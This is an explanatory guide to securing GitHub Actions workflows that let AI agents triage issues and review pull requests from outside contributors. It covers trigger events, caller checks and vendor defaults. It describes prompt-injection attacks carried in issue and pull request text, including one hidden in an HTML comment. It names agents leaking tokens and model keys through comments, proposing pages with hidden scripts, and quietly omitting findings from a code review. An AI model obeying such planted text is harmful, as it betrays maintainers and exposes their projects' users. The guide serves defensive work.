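# Securing CI workflows that run AI agents on issues and pull requests from outside contributors

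## What happens when an outsider's issue or pull request starts an AI agent?

Software projects use GitHub to store their code and discuss changes to it. On a public project, anyone with an account can open an issue (usually a bug report or a request), comment on one, or propose a code change by sending a pull request. Outsiders normally send pull requests from a fork, a copy of the repository that they control, and a maintainer decides whether to accept the change. When something happens in a repository, GitHub Actions can run automated procedures called continuous integration (CI) workflows, which do things like test a proposed change or publish a release. A growing number of these workflows include an AI agent, a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or GitHub's own interface, to act on what it reads.

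Maintainers use these agents to triage issues, review pull requests, fix failing tests and update documentation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made component for running them. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched GitHub's code in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These figures measure adoption and are weak evidence of exposure, because a file that refers to an agent does not necessarily let outsiders start it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 AI workflows from 10,792 repositories for exposure. They confirmed 496 flaws through which an outsider's text could steer an agent, or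 a script that used the agent's output. The true number is probably higher, because the scanner could find only the patterns its makers had thought of.

### One issue, from start to finish

Suppose a project wants to label every new issue as a bug, question, feature request and so on. GitHub gives this as an example use of Actions, and GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) presents issue triage as the "hello world" of agent automation, the first thing a newcomer builds. A maintainer adds a workflow file to the repository. The file names the event that starts the workflow (here, the opening of an issue) and one or more jobs. A job is a series of steps that run on one machine, called the runner.

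An account unknown to the project opens an issue about a crash. This triggers the workflow, and GitHub starts a fresh virtual machine as the runner. In the simplest configuration, the agent reads the issue before any maintainer does.

When the job starts, GitHub creates a GITHUB_TOKEN, a temporary credential that lets the job act on the repository. According to GitHub, the token works only for the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The permissions the maintainer chose determine whether the job can use the token to read issues, edit labels or push code.

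The job also needs a way to pay for the model, so the maintainer has stored a key as a secret, GitHub's term for a credential that a project keeps out of its code and supplies to a workflow when needed. Anthropic tells maintainers to pass the key to Claude Code Action this way. Unlike the token, the key does not expire when the job ends, and a thief could use it from anywhere.

The workflow then assembles the prompt. Wang and colleagues reproduce a simplified labelling workflow from OpenAI's own Codex repository, and its prompt is only a few lines long. It contains an instruction to choose labels for the issue, followed by the issue's title and body and the format for the answer. GitHub fills in the title and body from the event, so the maintainer's text and the outsider's end up in a single block.

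The agent first reads the block. In GitHub Next's version, it then calls tools to look through the code and other issues, apply labels from a permitted set of seven, and post a friendly comment that mentions the issue's author and explains the choice. In the Codex example, the agent only returns a list of labels, and an ordinary script applies them. The token expires when the job ends.

A pull request from a fork works much the same way, with two complications. The agent may read the contributor's files as well as the title and description, and some agents treat certain files as guidance from the project's owner. Also, whether GitHub gives the workflow access to secrets depends on which event triggered it.

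### Why this is not ordinary script injection

Prompt injection is text placed where an AI agent will read it, written to make the agent follow the writer's instructions. An outsider's issue could contain both a genuine bug report and a sentence addressed to the agent, which a maintainer might not see. Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in public repositories, across workflows built on several vendors' agents. One was in an HTML comment, which a browser hides but the agent still reads.

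GitHub Actions workflows were vulnerable to injection before they ran AI agents. GitHub's *Script injections* describes the older kind, in which a maintainer writes a shell script that pastes a pull request's title straight into a command. GitHub inserts the title before the shell runs, so a title with the right punctuation can end the intended command and begin another. To fix this coding mistake, GitHub recommends putting the title into a variable first, which keeps it out of the script's text. The shell then handles the title as a value, whatever characters it contains.

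The labelling agent has no equivalent fix, because its task is to read the issue, and an agent that the issue could not influence could not label it either. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the attacker has to control. Script injection requires control over syntax, the exact characters that an interpreter parses, whereas an agent is open to "semantic influence", so ordinary sentences are enough. A maintainer can therefore follow the vendor's instructions exactly, write no faulty code, and still have a workflow that a stranger can steer.

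### What a stranger could gain

Stolen credentials are the most obvious harm. *Under the hood*, GitHub's account of the security design of its own agent product, explains that everything in a job shares one trust domain by default. Tokens and keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read. An agent with command-line access can therefore get credentials it doesn't need for labelling, and can publish them simply by posting a comment. The severity depends on the credential, since a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN expires when the job ends, but a key for the model or for publishing packages works until someone revokes it.

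In the best-known case, which went beyond theft, someone published an unauthorised release of the command-line version of Cline, an AI coding tool, in February 2026. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker gained initial access through instructions in an issue, then used poisoned cache data to reach the workflow that published releases.

Even if an injected agent steals nothing, it can make unwanted changes to the repository on the stranger's behalf if it can edit files, open pull requests or comment. Microsoft describes a fork of a large documentation project in which the text of an issue led an agent to propose a page with a hidden script. If a maintainer had merged the proposal, the script would have run in readers' browsers. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork for practice. GitHub also worries about more mundane outcomes, such as an agent that floods maintainers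 with pointless issues and pull requests.

Where the agent reviews code, an outside contributor may only want it to give a bad change a clean review. Isbarov and colleagues consider one form of this the hardest attack to address with workflow controls. It is hard to address because the agent does nothing forbidden. The agent leaves out a finding it would otherwise have made, so no credential leaves the machine and no strange command appears in the log. The damage comes later, when a maintainer or an automatic merge rule relies on the review.

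The last harm is an inflated bill, which OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, calls "denial-of-wallet" in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*. Isbarov and colleagues padded a pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asked for a very long answer. A run cost $1.11 in model charges when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111, plus 400 minutes of machine time. A company could easily absorb that, but it would be a nuisance for a volunteer. Because refusals also cost money, a model that resisted every injection would not solve this problem.

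### The three conditions

An injection can generally do serious damage only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to something valuable, and can act or send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) focuses on data theft, so its third condition is the ability to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens that condition to include changing the state of a system, which suits CI better because a bad push to the code can do as much harm as a leak. Under Meta's rule, an agent that works without supervision should meet no more than two of the three conditions in one session.

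The simplest labelling workflow meets all of these conditions. The issue is untrusted text, and the token and the model's key are worth stealing. The agent could leak them in its comment, which the outsider can read if the project is public.

Each control a maintainer can add removes or weakens one of these conditions. Restricting which events start the agent, checking who triggered it, and requiring a maintainer to approve the run all reduce the amount of unreviewed, untrusted text that reaches the agent. Preventing a contributor's files from loading as the owner's guidance removes the most influential form of that text. Narrow token permissions and fewer secrets leave less to steal, as does a runner that GitHub destroys after one job, because it holds nothing from earlier jobs. Making all changes in a separate job that has no agent, and filtering the network addresses the runner may contact,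 limit what a misled agent can do. Each control also has a drawback. For example, a triage agent that reads only trusted people's issues is quite safe from strangers, but it is of little use to a project that gets most of its issues from them.

The scheme addresses theft and tampering better than the other two harms. A reviewing agent that has no secrets and can only post its opinion can still post a wrong one, and running any agent costs money. Meta lists misinformation in the agent's response among the lesser consequences that its rule does not cover. That gap is more serious in a CI workflow, because the agent's response may determine whether a change is merged.

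### Telling the agent not to obey

The easiest control to add would be a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to treat everything in the issue as data, never as instructions. Microsoft recommends this, along with a statement of the agent's single job. It is worth the minute it takes because it blocks simple attacks and makes the agent more predictable, but it doesn't enforce a limit the way a token without write permission does.

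The reason is that a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. That text includes both the maintainer's warning and the stranger's instruction, and which one the model follows is a matter of probability. A database can guarantee that a value in a properly built query will never run as a command, but no current model offers a similar guarantee, and David C thinks there is a good chance that none ever will.

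Experiments support this when the attacker can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two well-known wording defences. One sets off part of the prompt with special markers, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. An automated search for successful phrasings beat both more than 95% of the time. Human testers also produced 265 successful attacks against the markers and 178 against the repetition. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds against nine defences, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's replies before releasing them withstood 15,000 attacks. However, that test covered only keeping known secrets out of replies, and a filter for a known secret is much easier to write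 than one for a dishonest code review.

Training the model works better than wording the prompt. *SecPO* (2026) reports a training method that cut the average success rate of adaptive attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, from 92.6% to 9.2% while keeping the model about as useful as before. Isbarov and colleagues also found that six of the nine models in their main comparison refused every planted instruction that arrived through an issue or a pull request description. These results improve a maintainer's odds, but an attacker who can choose from tens of thousands of workflow files can still succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

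OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about coding agents: "Instructions alone are a weak defense." Something independent of the agent has to limit the harm a manipulated agent can do. David C relays a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who opens an issue cannot edit labels, push code or read the project's keys. Under this rule, the agent that reads the issue should not be able to either, so another part of the workflow has to apply the label.

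## Which events should be allowed to start the agent?

GitHub already applies something close to this rule to one event. When an outside contributor opens a pull request from a fork, the ordinary `pull_request` event starts a job that can read the repository but cannot change it or access its secrets. The other events that an outside contributor can trigger start jobs with much more access. The maintainer chooses the event in the first few lines of the workflow file and can easily choose the wrong one, because two of the names differ by one word.

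The table compares the five events that matter most for agents. Most of it comes from GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* and from *Triggers and Privilege*, a community guide to workflow security. The default branch is the main version of the project's code, which outsiders cannot edit.

| Event | Whose workflow file runs | What the token may do | Secrets present? | Can a stranger fire it? |
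|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | The contributor's version | Read | No | Yes, though GitHub may hold the run for approval |
| `pull_request_target` | The project's, from the default branch | Read and write | Yes | Yes, unless a policy blocks the event |
| `issues` | The project's, from the default branch | Read and write | Yes | Yes |
| `issue_comment` | The project's, from the default branch | Read and write | Yes | Yes |
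| `workflow_run` (fires after another workflow) | The project's, from the default branch | Read and write | Yes | Indirectly, by firing the workflow that comes before it |

"Read and write" is a ceiling, since the maintainer can give the job less.

Most of the other columns follow from the one on workflow files. For `pull_request`, GitHub runs the file from the merge commit, a trial combination of the contributor's change and the project's code, so a contributor can rewrite the workflow itself. If the job had secrets, the contributor could add a step that sends them elsewhere, without needing prompt injection, so GitHub withholds them. For the other four events, GitHub runs the file from the default branch, which only trusted people can change, and supplies the secrets and a token with write access.

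Some details are easy to miss:

- A comment on a particular line of a pull request's code fires `pull_request_review_comment`, which has the same restrictions as `pull_request`. A comment in the general conversation below the same pull request fires `issue_comment`, which has none of them.
- By default, `issue_comment` fires when someone creates, edits or deletes a comment, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. A maintainer who doesn't want to pay for a new run at every edit has to limit the event to new comments.
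- `pull_request_target` used to take its workflow file from whichever branch the pull request was aimed at. An old branch could still contain a flaw that the maintainers had fixed on the main one. Since 8 December 2025 the file always comes from the default branch, as GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced.

The `issues` event has no restricted counterpart. Maintainers can choose between a weak and a powerful event for pull requests, but a workflow that responds to a new issue always starts with access to the secrets. The same is true of GitHub's own agent product, Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, explains that it turns plain-English instructions into standard Actions files, so the same events start it.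 The product gives the agent read-only access by default, but InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that this protection doesn't cover write permissions or custom jobs that a maintainer adds.

### The missing key

The safe event, `pull_request`, prevents an AI reviewer from working on pull requests from forks. GitHub withholds secrets from these runs, including the model's key, so the agent fails when it first tries to contact the model. Pasting the key into the workflow file would publish it. Even an agent that needed no key could not post its review, because the run's token is read-only and does not allow commenting.

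Collaborators who push branches to the repository itself don't have this problem, since their `pull_request` runs get secrets. Automatic review therefore works for trusted collaborators but not for outside contributors, whose code most needs checking.

GitHub has slightly loosened the constraint for its own agent by letting Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant, run in Actions on the built-in GITHUB_TOKEN. Projects no longer have to store a personal access token for it. A maintainer should test this on a fork before relying on it, because the token there is read-only and the agent still couldn't post its findings.

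The obvious workaround is `pull_request_target`, which responds to the same pull request activity but supplies both the key and a token with write access. Switching to it can be a one-word edit. GitHub created the event for similar jobs, such as labelling outsiders' pull requests or posting the result of a check, so it isn't an odd choice for an AI reviewer.

Switching to `pull_request_target` also removes an approval requirement that the maintainer may think still applies. Cloud Posse, which publishes open-source infrastructure code, had long required a maintainer's approval before outsiders' pull requests could start workflows. In *Security Update*, the company says it is easy to assume that this rule covers `pull_request_target` too, but workflows using that event start without approval as soon as the pull request opens. Cloud Posse removed its last preview workflow of this type after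 the security researcher Aviv Donenfeld reported it.

### Pwn requests, with and without code

The best-known security problem with `pull_request_target` doesn't involve AI. Most workflows begin with actions/checkout, GitHub's standard component for copying code onto the runner. Under `pull_request_target`, it copies the project's default branch unless configured otherwise. A maintainer who wants to test the contributor's change points it at the fork's code instead. Copying the code is harmless in itself, but the next step usually builds or tests it, which runs the contributor's code with the project's token and secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

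The step that runs the code can look harmless. GitHub warns that installing a project's dependencies is enough to run it, and that configuration files can also contain commands. Socket, a software security company, traces public discussion of the risk back to at least 2021, and projects were still being compromised through it years later. The Hacker News's list of victims includes the build system Nx, the analytics company PostHog, the web library project TanStack and a package for the Emacs text editor. In November 2026, two security developers at the Python Software Foundation published a guide to dangerous triggers. In the extract in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026), they write that these triggers have "repeatedly" caused real incidents.

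GitHub advises anyone considering the event to ask whether the workflow ever executes the code it has copied. For a fixed list of steps, a maintainer can answer by reading the workflow file. This is much harder for an agent with a shell, because the agent chooses its commands during the run. Even without an injection, it might run the contributor's tests because that is a sensible way to review a change. The run would then be a pwn request, even though the workflow file contains no build step. If an agent has both a shell and a fork's code, it is safest to assume that the code will run.

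Keeping the fork's code off the runner doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the workflow checks out only the default branch, and the agent reads the pull request's title, description and list of changes through GitHub's API. The stranger's text can still steer the agent into misusing the token and the key without any of the fork's code running. GitHub considers `pull_request_target` safe by default because "only trusted code from the default branch runs", which is a good argument about scripts but doesn't account for an agent that acts on what it reads.

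The same is true of `issues` and `issue_comment`, where there may be no contributed code. The attack on Cline, for example, began with an issue.

### What GitHub changed in 2026

GitHub made three changes affecting these events in 2026. One makes pwn requests harder to write by accident, another lets administrators centrally restrict which events and people can start workflows, and the third turns `pull_request_target` off by default in many public repositories.

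On 18 June 2026 GitHub released version 7 of actions/checkout, which blocks the checkout of a fork's pull request code in `pull_request_target` runs. It also blocks it in `workflow_run` runs if a pull request event started the earlier workflow. The step fails if it is set to check out the fork's repository, the pull request's head or merge reference, or the corresponding commits. A maintainer can override the block with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting, which GitHub named to stand out in a code review.

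GitHub planned to extend the refusal to older supported versions on 16 July, but postponed this on 15 July. The extension was in place by 30 July, when TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reported that workflows naming only a supported major version, such as v4, had received it automatically. Version 1 does not get it. Workflows that name an exact commit or a minor or patch release keep the old behaviour until they are updated by hand or by an update tool. This slightly disadvantages careful projects, because naming an exact commit is a recognised defence against tampering with the component.

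The new check leaves several routes open:

- A script can fetch the fork's code with git or with GitHub's command-line tool.
- A workflow can download and run a file that an earlier run on the fork produced.
- Other events, including `issue_comment`, can still copy a fork's code.
- A workflow can copy code from an unrelated third-party repository.
- Pull requests from branches in the same repository work as before.

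Two of these matter a lot for agents. First, an agent with a shell can fetch the fork's code itself, using tools that the check does not cover. Second, many projects let people start an agent with a comment, which triggers the `issue_comment` event. Socket calls the change "a guardrail, not a complete solution", which seems right, because it will prevent many ordinary mistakes but does nothing about instructions in a title or description.

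GitHub also prevents a `pull_request_target` run from writing to the default branch's cache, a store of files that later runs reuse, unless the maintainer explicitly allows it. The run can still read the cache, but the restriction makes it harder for an attacker to move from one compromised run to a more powerful workflow, as the Cline attacker did with poisoned cache data.

**Workflow execution protections** are allow lists that GitHub checks before a run begins. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub opened them for public preview on 18 June and made them generally available on 17 September. Administrators can set them for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise.

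An event rule lists the events that may start workflows, and an actor rule lists who may start them, by name, repository role or type of bot. Previously, anyone with permission to change the code could also start workflows, but an actor rule can separate these permissions. Since September, a rule can apply to particular workflow files, so a project can let every contributor start its tests but only maintainers start its agent.

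The main advantage of setting the rule outside the workflow file is that one badly written file can't undo it. In its 2026 security roadmap, GitHub argues that rules scattered over many workflow files are hard to audit and easy to get wrong. An organisation with hundreds of repositories could forbid `pull_request_target` everywhere without having to find each file that uses it.

An actor rule controls who starts the run, but for agents the danger comes from whoever wrote the text. A maintainer who starts the agent on a stranger's issue satisfies the rule, but the agent still reads the stranger's text. The maintainer may have checked the issue first, which helps, but a quick look can miss hidden text. A rule strict enough to keep strangers from starting the agent also prevents instant triage of their issues.

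According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, evaluate mode helps administrators find out what a rule would break by recording the runs it would have blocked while letting them continue. Smith notes that GitHub's documentation lists the mode as a feature of Enterprise Cloud, a paid plan. A small project that writes its own rule may therefore have to turn the rule on and see what stops working.

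The change most likely to affect an existing AI reviewer is a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories. It applies only to repositories that no event policy already covers. It does not apply to private or internal repositories, or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves.

GitHub first set enforcement for 2 November 2026. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) moved it to 2 December and scheduled two trial periods, from 16:00 to 18:00 UTC on 9 and 16 November. During those hours, GitHub would refuse to run the affected workflows and show an error. Outside them, the policy would stay in evaluate mode, so workflows would run with warnings. Whether enforcement began on 2 December is unconfirmed, but maintainers can check the policy insights in their repository's settings.

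Once the block is in force, AI reviewers and harmless labelling scripts that depend on `pull_request_target` stop working on every pull request. The maintainer can switch them to another event, go without them, or write a policy that allows the event. Allowing it for the whole repository is quickest, but removes the protection. It is better to allow it only for specific workflow files. The maintainer can then allow a script that labels pull requests by the folders they touch, and keep the agent blocked until they have limited what its job can do.

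The default block also does not cover `issues` or `issue_comment`, both of which can pass a stranger's text to an agent that holds secrets. The policy will probably do more against pwn requests than against prompt injection, and some maintainers may move their agents to `issue_comment`, where neither the block nor the new checkout applies.

### Slower ways to start the agent

A maintainer who gives up instant AI review of outside contributions has a few alternatives. Most make the contributor wait for a person, so the delay depends on how often somebody checks the project. It may be an hour at a company with staff on duty, and it could easily be weeks on a volunteer's side project.

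The maintainer can start the agent by hand with the `workflow_dispatch` event and tell it which pull request to read. Outside contributors can't trigger this event, so they can't run up the bill by opening a hundred pull requests. They have to wait for the maintainer, as they would for a human review, and the agent mainly saves the maintainer's time. Starting the agent by hand suits long code reviews but makes little sense for labelling issues, because a maintainer who reads an issue to decide whether to run the agent could label it themselves.

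A scheduled run needs no one to be present. If the agent runs once a night, a contributor waits up to 24 hours, or about 12 on average if submissions arrive evenly through the day. The project can also cap how many items the agent handles each night, which limits the cost.

But a schedule is a weak defence against injection. Outside contributors can no longer choose when the agent runs, but it still reads their text, possibly before any maintainer has. If the agent handles many issues in one session, a malicious issue could also influence how it handles the others. Using a separate session for each issue would avoid this but cost somewhat more.

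With a comment command, the agent runs only after a maintainer types an agreed phrase under the pull request. The contributor still has to wait for the maintainer, but the maintainer needs only a few seconds and can comment from a phone. Anyone can trigger `issue_comment`, so the workflow has to check who wrote the comment, and an actor rule on the agent's workflow file can back up that check. Whoever writes the workflow also needs to be careful about any code it checks out, because the new version of `actions/checkout` does not block a fork's code on this event.

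The safest choice is to run no agent on fork pull requests. The project's ordinary tests still run under `pull_request`, without secrets, and a person reviews the changes. Contributors wait no longer than they did before the project had an agent, but they lose early feedback. They may wait several days to learn that they forgot a test, which an agent could have pointed out within minutes.

For pull requests, the comment command looks like the best default for most public projects. It takes the maintainer little effort and keeps the agent from running on anything that no one has glanced at. A project with few outside contributors could reasonably do without the agent. If instant review matters, the project can have an unprivileged `pull_request` run collect the material and a later workflow use the key, though that later workflow still receives untrusted text.

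Issues are different because a labeller loses most of its value if it has to wait for a person. It is reasonable to let the `issues` event start the agent immediately, provided that the job can do almost nothing beyond suggesting labels. The worst outcome of a successful injection is then a wrong label and a small bill. An agent that can also push code or publish packages should not start on an event that any stranger can trigger.

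## How can a workflow check who is asking?

A comment command needs a caller check, a condition that lets the agent start only for certain people or bots. Maintainers usually have the workflow test the label GitHub gives the commenter, look up the commenter's current permission on the repository, or compare the username with a list.

### Writing the check

The simplest check uses the author association, GitHub's label for how the author of an issue, comment or pull request relates to the repository. The label arrives with the event, so the workflow can test it in one line:

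```yaml
if: contains(fromJSON('["OWNER", "MEMBER", "COLLABORATOR"]'), github.event.comment.author_association)
```

If the test fails, GitHub skips the job without starting a runner. *Claude Code Review*, a workflow file from the router software project OpenWrt, uses this test and also requires an agreed phrase, "/claude".

GitHub defines eight values for the label:

| Value | What it means | Does the person have write access? |
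|---|---|---|
| `OWNER` | Owns the repository | Yes |
| `MEMBER` | Belongs to the organisation that owns the repository | Not necessarily |
| `COLLABORATOR` | Has accepted an invitation to collaborate on the repository | Not necessarily |
| `CONTRIBUTOR` | Has committed to the repository before | Not necessarily |
| `FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR` | Has not committed to the repository before | Normally no |
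| `FIRST_TIMER` | Has not committed to anything on GitHub before | Normally no |
| `MANNEQUIN` | Is a placeholder for an unclaimed user | No |
| `NONE` | Has no association with the repository | Normally no |

The label describes the person's relationship to the repository, and a workflow can infer what they are allowed to do only when the label is `OWNER`. In a repository owned by an organisation, for example, an invited collaborator may have any role from read-only to administrator.

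A live query is more direct. The workflow asks GitHub for the caller's permission while it is running, and continues only if the answer is `admin` or `write`:

```bash
gh api "repos/$REPO/collaborators/$CALLER/permission" --jq '.permission'
```

According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for collaborators*, the permission level that the API returns reflects the highest role the person holds from any source, including teams and the organisation. The only possible values are `admin`, `write`, `read` and `none`, so GitHub reports its "maintain" role as `write` and its "triage" role as `read`. A volunteer who sorts issues under the triage role therefore fails a test for write access. A project that wants to admit such volunteers can test a second field, `role_name`, which gives the exact role.

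The access that the workflow's own token needs is less clear. According to GitHub's documentation, the token needs only permission to read repository metadata. But Tanna (2025), in *What level of access do I have on that GitHub repository?*, got an error requiring push access when querying someone else's project, and rwgk (2026), a developer at NVIDIA, reports that the workflow needs `contents: write`, which lets a job change the code. A maintainer should test which permission the query needs before relying on it. If it needs write access, the query should run in a small separate job so that the agent's job doesn't get the same token.

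The workflow should also deny access when a query fails. In *chore*, a commit note from the AI software project LangChain, Daugherty describes a check that had never worked. It was meant to look up whether a person belonged to the organisation, but the GITHUB_TOKEN doesn't have permission for that lookup, so GitHub always returned an error. The script didn't handle the error, and the whole job crashed. Daugherty replaced the check with the permission query.

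The third option is a named allowlist:

```yaml
if: contains(fromJSON('["alice", "bob"]'), github.event.sender.login)
```

Here `sender` is the account that triggered the event, as GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* explains. The list needs its square brackets because `contains` would search plain text such as "alice,bob" for any matching fragment, and an account called "ali" would pass. An allowlist is easy to understand, but someone has to remember to update it when a maintainer leaves.

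### Four callers who are easy to misjudge

The checks agree about owners and complete strangers. They disagree about some of the people in between:

| Caller | Passes the association test above? | Passes a query for write access? | Passes a named list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past contributor with no role | No, unless the test includes `CONTRIBUTOR` | No | Only if named |
| Organisation member without write access | Yes | No | Only if named |
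| Maintainer whose membership is private | Sometimes not | Yes | Only if named |
| Bot that runs as a GitHub App | Probably not | No, the query covers only user accounts | Only if named |

One accepted spelling fix is enough to give someone `CONTRIBUTOR` status. A bot that helps run Apache ECharts, a charting library, counted these people as committers until Ovilia (2020) removed the value from its list in *fix*. An attacker could send a small, useful fix first to get this status, so an agent with write access shouldn't start for everyone who has it.

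A person with the `MEMBER` label may not have write access, because an organisation can give its members read-only access by default, or no special access at all. A comment in OpenWrt's workflow file describes the condition as admitting "users with write access", but the condition also admits members who lack it. The action that runs next, a modified copy of Anthropic's, may well refuse those members with a check of its own.

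GitHub lets people hide their membership of an organisation, and this can hide it from the workflow too. *fix(pr-review): API-fallback collaborator check + authorized_users input* (cbeaulieu-gt, 2026) fixes a review workflow that blocked maintainers because their pull requests arrived with the author association `CONTRIBUTOR`. It adds a permission query for people who fail the association test, and a list of authorised users. rwgk saw the same wrong association but attributes it to the pull requests coming from forks. Whichever explanation is right, adding `CONTRIBUTOR` to the workflow's condition is a poor fix, because it would also admit every past contributor.

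The permission query works for user accounts but not for GitHub Apps, according to Tanna, so a workflow normally has to list trusted bots separately. *fix(ci): use author_association instead of org API for pr-gate*, a change to one project's merge rules, combines the association test with a list of trusted bots, which contains only Google's coding agent Jules.

Newcomers can also have the wrong label. *First-contribution autolabeler*, a fix to a workflow for the Zed code editor, works around a suspected GitHub bug that gives first-time contributors `NONE` instead of either first-time value. A condition that blocks only the two first-time values would let these people through, so it is safer to list the values that are allowed.

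For an agent that can change code, checking people with a live query and bots against a short list seems best. The association test takes less work, but using it as a first filter would bring back the problem with private members. Requiring a phrase such as "/claude" can keep the query from running on every comment.

### The checks built into the agents' actions

Some maintainers don't need to write any of this, because the action that runs the agent already checks the caller.

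**Claude Code Action** makes two checks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. On issue and pull request events, the person who triggered the run must have write access. On every event, the action rejects bots unless the maintainer has listed them in `allowed_bots`, partly to keep bots from triggering the agent in a loop. Scheduled runs skip the first check because the event has no author, but the bot check still applies. GitHub attributes a scheduled run to a user, usually whoever last changed the schedule, so the action can start rejecting scheduled runs after a bot edits the schedule.

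The `allowed_non_write_users` setting admits named people who lack write access, but only if the maintainer also supplies a GitHub token for the run. Anthropic's *Security* guide calls the setting "a significant security risk" and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. When the setting is on, the action also tries to remove credentials from the environment of any commands Claude runs. The guide says this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

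Allowed bots get less scrutiny than people. The action doesn't check their permissions, and they don't have to be installed on the repository. The guide therefore recommends listing each allowed bot by name.

Anthropic also publishes `claude-code-base-action`, a lower-level component that runs the same agent as `claude-code-action` but doesn't check the caller's permissions. The names are similar enough that a maintainer could easily copy the wrong one and assume the check was there.

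**Codex Action** also requires write access by default, according to OpenAI's *Security*. `allow-users` admits people in addition to those with write access. `allow-bots` admits trusted GitHub bots such as `github-actions[bot]`, and `allow-bot-users` admits other bots by name. An older README, *codex action*, describes `allow-bots` more broadly, as letting GitHub Apps and bot accounts in general skip the write-access check. A project that uses an old release should check how `allow-bots` behaves in that release before turning it on.

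**Gemini CLI Action** had no control over who could start the agent when Wang and colleagues reviewed it in 2026. As a result, a stranger's issue could cause Google's own example triage workflow to relabel a different issue. The agent returned issue numbers along with labels, and a later script checked that the labels were valid but not that the numbers belonged to the issues under review. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw, and added the need for access controls to its security guidelines. The guidelines don't stop anyone from starting the agent, so a maintainer using this action should add a check on the caller to the workflow.

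### Why projects let everyone in

The write-access default is safe, but when an outside contributor mentions `@claude` in an issue, Claude Code Action's run fails and Claude doesn't reply. Anthropic lists missing write access among the things to check when Claude isn't responding. The default suits an agent that writes code on request, but an agent that labels new issues has to run on outsiders' issues too.

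Both settings for people accept a wildcard. With `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` or `allow-users: "*"`, anyone with a GitHub account can start the agent, even though the check is still in the workflow file.

The vendors have used the wildcard themselves. Wang and colleagues show that the issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository sets `allow-users` to `"*"`. Anthropic's example workflow for triaging issues also shipped with the wildcard, according to Tenki, a company that sells a code reviewer. Vendors' examples matter because people copy them. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows based on Google's triage example or close variants of it.

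A wildcard is harder to justify for bots than for people. Anthropic's *Security* guide warns that on a public repository, `allowed_bots: "*"` may let anyone's App start the agent with a prompt that the App supplies. The maintainer may have meant to admit only two or three familiar bots. OpenAI's `allow-bot-users` doesn't accept a wildcard, which seems the better design because a project can list the bots it uses, unlike the people who might report a bug.

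Some tools now look for these settings. Sisaku Security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* describes a scanner rule that flags `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` as high severity. In February, *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) added an automatic warning to Anthropic's repository for the action. The warning appears as a comment on any pull request that adds or changes the setting, with a request for a security review. A warning suits the problem better than a ban because the wildcard is defensible for a job that can only suggest labels.

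Labelling everybody's issues and changing code therefore belong in separate workflows. If a project uses one workflow for both and loosens its check so that the labelling works, the looser check also applies to code changes.

### How many workflows have an effective check

Wang and colleagues provide the best figures on how often projects check the caller. They first collected 1,033 actions from GitHub's marketplace and from searches, then used a language model to read each action's documentation and settings. Only 21 (2%) had an explicit control on who could start them. This slightly overstates the problem, because 301 of the actions do not use a language model. If the 21 are all among the other 732, the share is still only about 3%.

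The TaintAWI scanner traces a stranger's text through a workflow file without running the workflow. It follows the text from the event into the agent's prompt, and from the agent's answer into later scripts. It then looks for a guard that would block strangers, such as a caller check, a label only maintainers can apply, or an approval step. It doesn't count an instruction to ignore prompt injection or a caller check with a wildcard as a guard.

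TaintAWI scanned 13,392 workflows and found a risky path in 881. An effective guard protected 362 of these (41%), and the scanner reported the other 519. The researchers checked every report by hand and judged 496 exploitable, leaving 23 false alarms. They based this judgment on reading the files and on assumptions about the attacker, so some of the 496 might resist a real attack for reasons the files don't show.

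Of the 362 protected workflows, 306 relied only on a check built into the action, 27 only on a condition their maintainers had written, and 29 on both. Because few maintainers add their own check, a project's safety depends largely on the action's default.

Combining two sets of the study's figures points the same way:

| Action | Built-in caller control? | Workflows using it | Confirmed flaws | Flaws per 100 workflows |
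|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2 |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Claude Code base action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8 |
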